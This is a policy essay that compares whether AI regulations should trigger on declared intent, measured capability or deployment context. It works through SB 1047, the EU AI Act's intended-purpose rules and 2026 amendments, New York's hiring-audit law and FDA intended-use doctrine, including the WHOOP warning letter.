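# Should AI Rules Trigger on Declared Intent, Measured Capability or Deployment Context?

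## What a regulatory trigger does and how it fails

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them. Few lawmakers want the same duties for a spam filter and a system that screens patients, so each law needs a trigger, which is the fact that decides whether a legal obligation applies. The obligation is what the company must then do, such as write a safety plan or pay for an independent audit.

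A law's trigger and its obligations are separate choices. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used the amount of computation spent on training a model as its main trigger. Its obligations included a safety plan and a duty to take reasonable care against disasters. Legislators could have kept both duties and attached them to another fact, such as the number of people using the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) sets aside most of the debate over the bill and criticizes the trigger, which many of the bill's critics disliked. The paper also points out that the trigger and the obligations need not match. A property of one model can bring a company under a law whose duties cover the company's conduct as a whole, including how it guards its secrets.

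### Three triggers, two cases

A rule can trigger on declared intent, meaning what the developer says the system is for. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the term *intended purpose* for the use a provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. The Act also defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. American medical device law has a similar term, *intended use*, which means what the responsible firm objectively intends, as shown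 by its statements, the device's design or the circumstances.

Lawmakers can instead go by capability, meaning what a system can do, regardless of what anyone says about it. They may test capability directly and set a *capability threshold*, a measured level of ability at which duties begin. Such tests depend on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation makes a strong model look weak. Lawmakers may also estimate capability from *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is counted in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Capability matters most for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into many products. *Systemic risk* is the EU Act's term for large-scale risk from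 the most capable general-purpose models. A model is presumed to belong to this class once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

The remaining option is *deployment context*, meaning the setting, users, decisions, permissions and scale of a system's actual use. A chatbot that suggests recipes differs from the same chatbot with authority to refuse loans only in its deployment context.

One law may use several triggers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, describes the EU Act as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The heaviest duties short of a ban fall on high-risk systems, and a system's intended purpose is a major factor in whether it counts as one. A survey of national rules, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), sorts provisions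 under the labels "use" and "capability", and adds "outcome" for rules aimed at a specified harmful result regardless of design or intent. It has no separate label for declared intent, which is understandable because a provider's statement of purpose is in effect a forecast of use, and that forecast can be wrong.

Two invented cases show how much hangs on the choice.

**Case A.** A company sells a general-purpose office assistant. Its terms of service exclude use in hiring. An employer with a subscription gives the assistant 400 job applications and asks it to rank the applicants. The assistant has no unusual abilities. The risk is that some applicants lose a fair chance at the job, and it comes from how this employer uses the assistant.

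**Case B.** A developer supplies a general-purpose model that is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in other people's software. Its instructions and advertising don't mention hacking. The risk comes from the ability itself and doesn't depend on a particular customer or workplace.

If the provider's word alone decided, both would escape. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), merely excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's overall presentation promotes that use.

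### Who knows, when, and who can check

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on governing AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains how to choose thresholds, which are numerical triggers. It defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. For example, the Federal Reserve more closely supervises American banks with $250 billion or more in assets. The report distinguishes four classes of threshold for AI, each with a precedent in another field.

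| Class | Possible AI threshold | Precedent in another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs |
| Cost | Compute or money that went into training | US air-pollution permits for facilities emitting 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the type |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software weaknesses | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
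| Impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users |

Training compute is in the cost class because it measures the resources used to train a model. Measured capability is in the model class. Deployment context is mostly in the impact class, in which Bommasani and colleagues include both the type and the amount of use. They name employment and housing among the uses that matter. Declared intent does not appear in the table. A statement of purpose is not a quantity, so it cannot be compared with a threshold value.

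Experts disagree about triggers based on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules for the most advanced ("frontier") AI to be triggered by facts about the company, and give $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development as an example. Bommasani and colleagues warn against the usual company measures, such as headcount. A headcount rule could miss Anthropic and OpenAI, which have few staff for their importance, yet cover a large firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. A trigger that counts only AI spending avoids much of this problem, but it would still miss an influential model from a developer that spends little.

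As a default, the California group would match the threshold to the aim of the law. If the aim is to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, the natural measure is test results for that ability. That would suit Case B. If the worry is harm from wide or sensitive use, impact is the better guide. The group then names three practical criteria. *Determination time* is when anyone can first know the quantity. *Measurability* is how hard the quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. *External verifiability* is whether someone outside the company can check the answer. The group wrote these criteria for numbers, but they work for all three triggers.

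Declared intent does well on the first two. The provider knows what it intends and can settle this before building anything, and a regulator can read the resulting documents in an afternoon. But the regulator can use them to check only what the provider said. In Case A the terms of service do exclude hiring, and the regulator would learn nothing about the employer by reading them more closely.

For a capability trigger, the answer depends on whether the law relies on compute or on tests. The developer holds both kinds of information at first. It can estimate training compute before training starts, and often does so for its own budget, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Test results come later. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that capabilities generally become measurable only after training, which makes them a poor trigger for duties about the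 training itself. Sources differ on who can check. LawAI calls compute easy to measure and verify, whereas Bommasani and colleagues observe that an outsider may need to monitor the developer's computing resources, and that outsiders may be able to reproduce a risk test. Both can be right, because compute is easy to count for anyone who can see the machines, and a hacking test, though hard to design well, can be repeated by anyone with access to the model. In Case B, a regulator would most need access to the model.

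Deployers, at the other end of the supply chain, know the deployment context. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains that providers know the scale of their training, but deployers control who uses the system, for what tasks and with what human checks. These facts emerge only once use begins. The provider in Case A may never learn of the ranking, and a developer who has released a model for anyone to download is even less likely to find out.

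Checking is harder still, as a New York City law shows. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools and post the results. The law applies if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, weighs it above every other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different legal duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and some may have decided that their tool carries too little weight to count. The study calls this situation "null compliance".

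### Misses and false alarms

A *miss* is a system that poses the risk a law is meant to address but falls outside the law's trigger. A *false alarm* is a system that falls inside the trigger without posing that risk. Lawyers call a definition under-inclusive if it produces misses and over-inclusive if it produces false alarms.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give examples of both. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger rivals at coding and mathematics, yet its training compute almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. They infer that compute thresholds already miss models with somewhat dangerous abilities. Their example of a false alarm is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have regulated AI in decisions affecting access to jobs and services. An employer advertising a vacancy on social media relies on an algorithm to decide who sees the advertisement. On their reading,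 the bill could have required the employer to produce an impact assessment and a risk management plan for posting it. A court might have read the bill more sensibly, but the employer would have had to rely on a court doing so.

Some error is unavoidable because most risks rise gradually, while a threshold divides models at a single point. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In an invented example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A low threshold catches 9 dangerous models and 40 harmless ones, while a higher threshold catches 6 dangerous models and 5 harmless ones. Raising the threshold therefore adds 3 misses and removes 35 false alarms. If compliance costs 300,000 euros per model, those 35 false alarms cost 10.5 million euros. Assuming that the duties prevent the harm, the higher threshold costs less overall only if a miss does less than 3.5 million euros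 of damage on average.

The break-even figure also depends on the obligation. If a 3,000-euro reporting form replaces the 300,000-euro duty, the break-even damage per miss drops to 35,000 euros, assuming the form prevents as much damage. It probably won't, but it may show a regulator where to look next. A crude trigger is tolerable when the obligation it imposes is light, and Bommasani and colleagues accordingly say that training compute, if lawmakers use it at all, may work best as a cheap first filter. False alarms also take up regulators' time, and Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that regulators have little technical staff to spare.

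### When firms move the trigger

Triggers can also fail through deliberate *gaming*, which means changing the feature a trigger depends on without changing the risk that feature stands for. LawAI links this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and considers compute thresholds especially vulnerable. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so compute can become a poor measure of risk.

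A simple condition shows when gaming pays. Let *K* be the cost of complying, *c* the cost of changing the observed fact, *p* the chance of a penalty and *F* its size. A firm that cares only about money avoids the rule when

*c* + *p* × *F* < *K*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance would cost the provider in Case A 300,000 euros. Rewriting its terms of service to exclude hiring would cost 5,000 euros and carry a 5% chance of a 1,000,000-euro penalty for a sham exclusion. Avoiding the rule would then cost 5,000 + 50,000 = 55,000 euros on average, so the firm rewrites its terms, and employers can still rank applicants as before.

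Now suppose that the trigger depends on what the product can do, and that avoiding it requires a 400,000-euro redesign. The redesign costs more than compliance even without a penalty, so the firm complies. Stopping the 5,000-euro route by enforcement alone would require a detection rate above 29.5%, or a penalty above 5.9 million euros at the old detection rate. Not every redesign is gaming, though. If the provider could spend 200,000 euros to reliably stop its assistant from ranking applicants, it would escape the duties by removing the risk they are meant to address.

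Real firms also weigh lost sales and their reputation, and they rarely know *p*. New York's experience allows a rough estimate. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of a state audit, reports that the city department in charge reviewed 32 companies' posted bias audits and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. If all of those were real, the department caught about 6%. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, so the expected penalty at that rate would be roughly $32,000. Employers that posted nothing may have been even less likely to be penalized, since enforcement relied on complaints. Publishing an audit could also give evidence to someone suing for discrimination, so compliance carried a legal risk on top of the auditor's fee.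 The department has since promised firmer enforcement, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

Rewriting a document is the easiest way to avoid a trigger, but there are others. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer that takes a model trained with less compute than the threshold and trains it further, again using less than the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a first run of 8 × 10^25 and a second of 4 × 10^25 total 1.2 × 10^26, but neither run crosses it alone. Unless the law adds the runs together, the developer avoids the duties even though the model's total training compute exceeds the threshold.

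A firm can also avoid a trigger by not testing for the property that would set it off. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if dangerous properties bring a developer under the law, developers have a reason not to investigate or disclose them. In Case B, a developer that never tests for hacking has no result to report. This concern is serious because regulators rely heavily on companies' own testing. But it applies less where the law requires the test or an outsider can run it.

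Firms can also shift the risk to someone else. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists this among the rational responses of firms whose duties grow with their assessed risk. A hiring exclusion can have this effect by leaving the employer to bear the consequences if something goes wrong.

Regulators can move a threshold after seeing harm, or after seeing firms cluster just below it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) offers the hypothesis that firms may then start searching along the new boundary. Under the condition above, a new threshold does little good if *c* stays at 5,000 euros.

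## Intended purpose under the EU AI Act

Whether an AI system counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends largely on what its provider says it is for. Article 3(12) defines this intended purpose to include the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider sets out. The intended purpose does not depend on how customers act or what the system is able to do.

The provider also classifies the system before it reaches the market, because a high-risk system must first meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can check the classification later. In its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission asks providers to describe a system's functions and uses clearly enough to leave no doubt about their scope.

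### Two routes into the high-risk class

The product route in Article 6(1) has two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, as lifts and many medical devices do. In this assessment, an outside body checks the product against the legal requirements.

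Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems whose intended purpose appears in Annex III. The annex names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk under this provision only if its purpose matches a specific use listed within one of these areas, such as recruiting or selecting people, or judging a person's creditworthiness. The list is exhaustive. The Commission must review it every year and can add uses, but a harmful use that nobody foresaw is not covered until it is added. No listed use describes breaking into other people's software, so the danger in Case B is left to the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models.

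Small differences in intended purpose can change how the Act classifies a system, even if the software is the same. In examples from the European Commission, a system that rates companies' credit is not high-risk as long as the provider does not intend it for judging people's personal finances. An accounting firm's money-laundering detector is not a law enforcement system if the firm runs it to meet its own legal obligations, but it could be one if the police had delegated the work to the firm.

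Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's risk class. The Commission reasons that human review doesn't change what the system is for, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. Under New York's hiring law, by contrast, an employer avoids the audit requirement if its staff give the tool's score little enough weight. The EU trigger is harder to avoid in this respect, because writing "a human makes the final decision" in the manual doesn't change the system's class.

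### Exceptions that providers grant themselves

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it meets any one of four conditions. The exemption exists because some tools do work too far removed from the decision to materially influence it. The draft guidelines illustrate the limits of each condition.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Work that can qualify | Work that goes too far |
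|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking applications |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Offering a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
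| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision | Recommending an outcome for a particular person |

The European Commission wants authorities to read these conditions narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also makes clear that nobody separately assesses how dangerous the system is, so a harmless system that meets none of the conditions stays in the high-risk class. The exceptions reduce false alarms, but they can also create misses, because a system that meets one condition can leave the class even if some risk remains.

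An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever of the four conditions it meets. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person's characteristics, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Sorting people by age or height need not be profiling, because it can be done without judging or predicting anything about them. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from a company's past recruitment decisions. The third condition in the table could cover this tool, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The rule therefore applies even when the person profiled is not the applicant. Software that deals with individual applicants, borrowers or pupils can avoid high-risk status for little other than clerical work.

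The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must record the system's purpose, the listed use it matches, the condition the provider relies on and why the system does no profiling. It must then register the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the record, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules, but these safeguards work only if an authority checks the provider's classification.

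A provider must register under this procedure if it admits that its system has a listed purpose but claims an exception. A provider that denies that its system has a listed purpose has nothing to register under the procedure. A firm that wants to avoid attention is therefore better off denying the purpose than claiming the exception, even if it has a good case for the exception.

The European Commission would assess a product as a whole even if its provider divided it into modules to gain exemptions. A hiring tool, for example, could have one module that extracts facts from CVs, another that groups the candidates and a third that displays one group first, each described as procedural. If their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, they count as a single system and the modules lose their individual exemptions. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate through linked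 actions. A function stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed material into the decision.

This should work well against a single firm that sells all three modules. The result is less clear if an employer buys them from three vendors and connects them itself, because no vendor has configured the combined system for hiring. The employer would then be the most likely to have the provider's duties.

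### The case for asking the provider

A provider can decide a product's intended purpose before building it. A company planning a CV-screening product therefore knows from the start that it will face the high-risk duties, and can collect suitable data and budget for the work. Most other providers can check the Act's list of high-risk uses, see that their product isn't on it, and end their high-risk assessment there.

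Intended purpose also determines what the duties require. Nobody can judge whether a system is accurate enough without knowing what it is for, because an error rate that is tolerable when sorting holiday photographs may be intolerable when sorting asylum claims. The European Commission therefore uses intended purpose both to classify a system and to judge whether it complies. If some other fact triggered the duties, a regulator would still need to know the system's purpose to judge compliance.

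Companies that sell specialised software also have a commercial reason to declare its purpose, since recruiters won't buy hiring software unless they know what it is for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns 2 million euros a year from recruiters and would lose a quarter of that by removing every mention of hiring from its materials. The loss of 500,000 euros is larger than the 300,000 euros that compliance costs in Case A, so the company does better to declare the purpose and comply. A trigger based on declared purpose therefore suits specialised software. It suits a general-purpose assistant much less, because employers can work out for themselves that the assistant reads CVs, so the provider loses little by not mentioning it.

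How predictable the trigger is depends on the Commission's guidelines. The draft has six pages on general principles, 13 on the product route and 148 on the uses in Annex III, according to a count by the law firm Alston & Bird, reported by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. That is long for a test whose main attraction is simplicity, although a provider need only read the part on its own field. The Act required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out three and a half months late, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

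### Vague marketing and bare disclaimers

Paragraph 12 of the draft covers systems with many purposes. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission deems those uses part of the intended purpose, and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The relevant materials include contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertising and technical documents.

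A provider therefore can't use vague wording as a defence. If it advertises an assistant "for every task in your office", the intended purpose includes recruitment, even if the provider never mentions it. A disclaimer doesn't help if the rest of the presentation contradicts it. If the terms exclude hiring but the provider's website offers a template for shortlisting candidates, the system is high-risk. Any limit on use has to be clear, concrete and the same across all the materials.

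A provider can still keep a use outside the intended purpose by excluding it consistently. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as falling outside the intended purpose. Ranking applicants with an office assistant is foreseeable whatever the provider writes, but it counts as misuse if the provider has excluded it everywhere, and as an intended use under paragraph 12 if the provider has left it open. Paragraph 12 concerns how the provider describes the limits and does not require the provider to make the assistant refuse such requests.

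This makes avoidance more expensive. Rewriting one clause cost the provider in Case A an expected 55,000 euros, including the penalty. Suppose a consistent exclusion costs 60,000 euros in new materials and lost sales, and cuts the chance of the 1,000,000-euro penalty from 5% to 1% because the exclusion is no longer a sham. The expected cost is then 60,000 + 10,000 = 70,000 euros. Compliance costs 300,000 euros, so the provider still saves money by excluding hiring more thoroughly. These numbers are invented, but the result would change only if a consistent exclusion cost several times as much.

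Paragraph 12 could also classify systems as high-risk for uses that never happen. A provider that forgets to exclude border control, for example, might be responsible for a high-risk system even if no border agency has ever used it. Cautious providers will probably respond by excluding every use in Annex III, whether or not they expect it. If they keep those exclusions consistent, many general-purpose assistants will no longer count as high-risk, and the responsibility will pass to customers.

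It is uncertain whether a court would accept the paragraph. Article 3(12) refers to the use "as specified" by the provider, and a company could argue that it has specified no use if it stays silent. The Commission can reply that a company advertising its product for every office task has specified all of those tasks. The Commission's reading seems better when a provider makes sweeping claims, but weaker when it merely describes its product's functions. American medical device law has a test of objective intent, which gives a regulator a stronger legal basis for looking beyond what a company says.

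### Safety components after the 2026 amendment

The draft directs authorities to look behind a provider's label, but a newer law appears at first to require them to accept it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), signed on 8 July 2026, amends the AI Act. Recital 7, part of its explanatory preamble, concerns safety components, on which the product route depends. Under the recital, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component does not have a safety function merely because it is built into a regulated product, and systems that serve only user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience have none.

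The amended Article 3(14) limits a manufacturer's ability to leave the high-risk class by choosing its words, which the recital alone would allow. It defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, which depends on intended purpose, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. New Article 6(1a) repeats the exclusion for convenience and efficiency features, but Article 6(1b) overrides it for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety.

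A hypothetical lift manufacturer adds an AI controller to shorten waiting times and describes its purpose as service efficiency, which implies that it has no safety function. Despite that description, the controller is a safety component under Article 6(1b) if a fault could make the lift move with its doors open. It may not be one if a separate mechanical lock prevents that movement.

The articles should prevail, since a recital helps to interpret a law but cannot override its operative text. So the product route has kept a test that doesn't depend on the provider's stated aim. (The amendment's new ban on sexual deepfake systems also reaches beyond intended purpose.) Disputes will probably move to the engineering question of what happens when a component fails, and the manufacturer holds most of the evidence on that.

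Two other changes narrow the product route. Under Article 6(1c), a product no longer meets the third-party assessment condition if it needs the assessment only for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The amendment also removes machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

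### The new timetable

The amendment postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the product route, partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. No provider has yet had to comply with the high-risk requirements, so judgments about how well this trigger works are based on the Act's text and on experience with other laws.

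Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that one unit on the market is enough to exempt the whole type and model. A company that lawfully sells a single copy of a CV screener in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without the new duties. This gives firms a reason to launch early, though a weaker one if they regularly redesign their software. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

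### When a customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a deployer, importer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. The same applies if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system.

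The original provider must normally help its successor. Under the text as amended by the European Parliament and Council, it has to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It can now be fined for refusing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers are not to turn the system into a high-risk one, an exclusion that also keeps the provider itself out of the high-risk class.

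The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the *provider* specifies in its materials, which an employer doesn't change by typing an unusual request. Yet Article 25 makes sense only if putting a system to a new use can count as changing its purpose. The Act doesn't specify how much use is needed, and one afternoon's experiment may differ from a standing procedure. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article, which may settle this.

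A deployer may also not know that it has become a provider. It has bought an ordinary subscription, and the database of exempted systems contains no warning because its supplier never claimed an exception. Official guidance may not reach it either. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers of Annex III systems must carry out from 2 December 2027. The template comes with a notice explaining who is covered, but an employer that believes it is using a harmless office tool has no reason to open it.

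Supervision can be divided too. If one company developed both the assistant and the underlying model, the EU's AI Office will generally supervise that company, while a national authority supervises the employer. The AI Office is then best placed to study how the assistant is advertised, and the national authority is best placed to discover how the employer uses it. The national authority can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

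### Case A under these rules

The office assistant in Case A is not part of a regulated product, so only the Annex III route is relevant. Ranking 400 job applicants is a form of selection, which Annex III lists. No exception applies, because the Commission does not count ranking as a narrow procedural task and an assistant that evaluates each candidate is profiling people. A recruiter's final check does not change this. If the employer had only asked the assistant to copy the applicants' names and qualifications into a spreadsheet, the exception for procedural tasks could well have applied.

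Who holds which duties depends on the provider's materials. If the provider advertises the assistant for all office work and mentions the hiring exclusion only in its terms of service, hiring is part of the intended purpose under paragraph 12. The assistant is then a high-risk system, and the provider must meet the requirements before selling it. The employer has the lighter duties of a deployer.

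If the provider has excluded hiring in its advertising, instructions, examples and contracts, the assistant is not high-risk when it goes on sale. An employer that uses it to rank applicants becomes the provider under Article 25, assuming that this use counts as a change of purpose. The employer must then show that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, probably without documentation from the company that built it. Few employers could do this, so their realistic choices are to stop ranking applicants with the assistant or to buy a product whose provider has declared hiring as its purpose.

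Either choice would protect the applicants, so the allocation of responsibility is defensible in principle. In practice, that protection depends on the employer knowing the rule or an authority finding out what the employer did. A rejected applicant is unlikely to learn which software produced the ranking.

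## Intended use in medical device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt for decades with sellers who deny the obvious purpose of their products. Under federal law, a product is a medical device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or functions of the body. Device makers have duties such as registration, quality controls and, for many products, obtaining FDA authorisation before sale. As in the EU AI Act, purpose triggers the rules, but American regulators and courts can reject the company's own account of that purpose.

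### Objective intent

The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the US regulation at 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can prove that intent from what they say or write, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances in which they distribute it.

If a company knows that customers use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises, the FDA can treat that knowledge as evidence that the company intends the use. Intended use can also change after the manufacturer sells the product. A distributor that intends a new use must supply labelling for it, much as a customer that repurposes an AI system can take on the provider's duties under the EU Act.

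For devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification, the regulation does not treat a firm as intending a new use *solely* because it knows that health care providers use its device in an unapproved way. Doctors often use devices for purposes outside the label, and without this limit a manufacturer could be selling an unauthorised product because it had read about such a use in a medical journal. The limit does not help a company that sells an unauthorised product directly to consumers.

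The same test decides whether a product is a drug, and many of the court cases concern drugs. The FDA collected dozens of these cases in the Federal Register (2021), the government's official journal, when it last revised the regulation.

| Product | How the seller presented it | Evidence of intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Balloons of laughing gas | No label at all | Sale in the parking lot at a rock concert |
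| Synthetic marijuana | Incense, "not for human consumption" | The sellers knew that customers bought it to consume |
| Latex gloves | Not for medical procedures | The only customer bought them for medical use |
| Pet food additive | A way to reduce pet odour | It contained an ingredient that killed bacteria in the animals' gut and mouth |

The sellers' statements had little effect in these cases. A disclaimer works badly when a product has one likely use and everyone involved in the sale knows that use.

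### The dispute behind the 2021 wording

The FDA took six years to settle the current text. It proposed a revision in 2015 and issued a final rule in January 2017, then delayed it after a petition against it. In March 2018 it postponed the changes indefinitely. It made a new proposal in September 2020, and the present wording took effect on 1 September 2021.

Some commenters on the 2020 proposal wanted the FDA to look only or mainly at promotional claims. This approach is attractive in practice because a company can know its legal position by reading its own advertising, which it controls, but it can't control its customers. The FDA replied in the Federal Register that Congress wrote "intended" in the statute and could have written "claimed". Four dissenting Supreme Court justices had made the same point in a tobacco case in 2000, but the majority left the question open. Lower courts have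 repeatedly considered all relevant evidence of intended use.

The agency's best argument was the case of a man who imported dextromethorphan, an active ingredient in some cough suppressants, and sold it for recreational use. Five customers died in the four months his company operated. Dextromethorphan was not a controlled drug, so prosecutors could not use the controlled-drug laws. They could charge him with selling a misbranded drug only because the courts looked past labels to the use he intended, and he received a 77-month sentence.

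Commenters also objected to the words "design or composition", fearing that firms would stop developing products with several possible uses if a regulator could infer intent from design. The FDA answered that it had long considered design without hindering such products, and gave the example of a stent whose size suits a different use from the one its maker claims. It added that it might not review a software function that a firm has locked out of a device, but that the firm must obtain any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. A technical lock is better evidence of intent than a sentence in the terms of service. Such a lock is harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, because their medical knowledge isn't a separate function that a developer can switch off.

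Commenters also argued that the rule burdens free speech if truthful statements can turn a lawful product into an unlawful one. The FDA answered that the law restricts the sale of the product and uses speech only as evidence of intent, a practice that courts have upheld in other areas of law.

### The European definition and Snitem

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation gives the manufacturer more control over a device's intended purpose than the American regulation does. It defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in sales materials and statements, and in the clinical evaluation. The AI Act's definition is closely similar. Unlike the American regulation, neither definition separately lists design, circumstances of sale or knowledge of actual use.

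In *Snitem* (case C-329/16), decided in December 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied an older version of the device definition to software. Snitem, a French trade association for medical technology, and Philips France had challenged a French certification requirement for software that helps doctors prescribe. The Court held that a program is a medical device if it uses an individual patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even if it never acts on the body itself. A program that only stores or transmits patient data is not a device, even when used in a hospital, because the manufacturer must intend a specifically medical purpose.

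*Snitem* therefore examines what each function does, but it does so to identify the manufacturer's purpose. An earlier judgment, *Brain Products* (2012), concerned a product that recorded human brain activity but that its maker said was not for medical use. The Court held that such a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, sports equipment that measures how organs function would need medical certification for no good reason. The preamble to the 2017 regulation similarly excludes general-purpose software, even when used in a healthcare setting, and software for lifestyle and well-being.

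A European manufacturer's advertising can still undermine its denial of a medical purpose, because the legal definition of intended purpose includes sales materials. But a manufacturer with consistent materials has a stronger defence in Europe than in the United States, where the FDA can rely on the product itself, as it did in 2025 against a maker of fitness wristbands.

### The WHOOP case

WHOOP's wristband has a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. After the user calibrates it once with an ordinary cuff, the software estimates blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. According to SGB Online, a sporting goods trade publication, WHOOP trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked its results against clinical readings.

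The company met FDA officials twice in May 2025 and wrote to them on 2 June. It argued that it did not intend the feature for diagnosis. It also relied on the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, under which software is not a device if its purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

The FDA rejected both arguments in a warning letter of 14 July 2025, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755*. It argued mainly that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure. The agency had already cleared other blood pressure products whose labels mentioned neither condition, and it saw no difference in intended use. It also cited the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge and WHOOP's promise of "medical-grade" insights. In the FDA's view, the company's disclaimers did not outweigh a design that produced blood pressure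 readings, and the agency had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

This reasoning makes an intent trigger similar to a capability trigger. If the output establishes the purpose, then a company that builds the function has declared its intent, even if it publishes a disclaimer. But the reasoning needs a limit. WHOOP pointed out in its public defence that wearables commonly track respiratory rate and heart rate variability without FDA clearance. Those measurements are also associated with disease. The agency's long record of regulating blood pressure devices gave it a reason to treat blood pressure output differently, but a developer with a new kind of output would have no such record to consult.

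The FDA also argued that the feature would not qualify for leniency even if it were intended for wellness, because estimating blood pressure "is not a low-risk function". A falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then delay treatment and suffer a stroke or heart attack. The FDA did not allege in its letter that WHOOP's estimates were inaccurate. WHOOP kept the feature on sale while talks continued.

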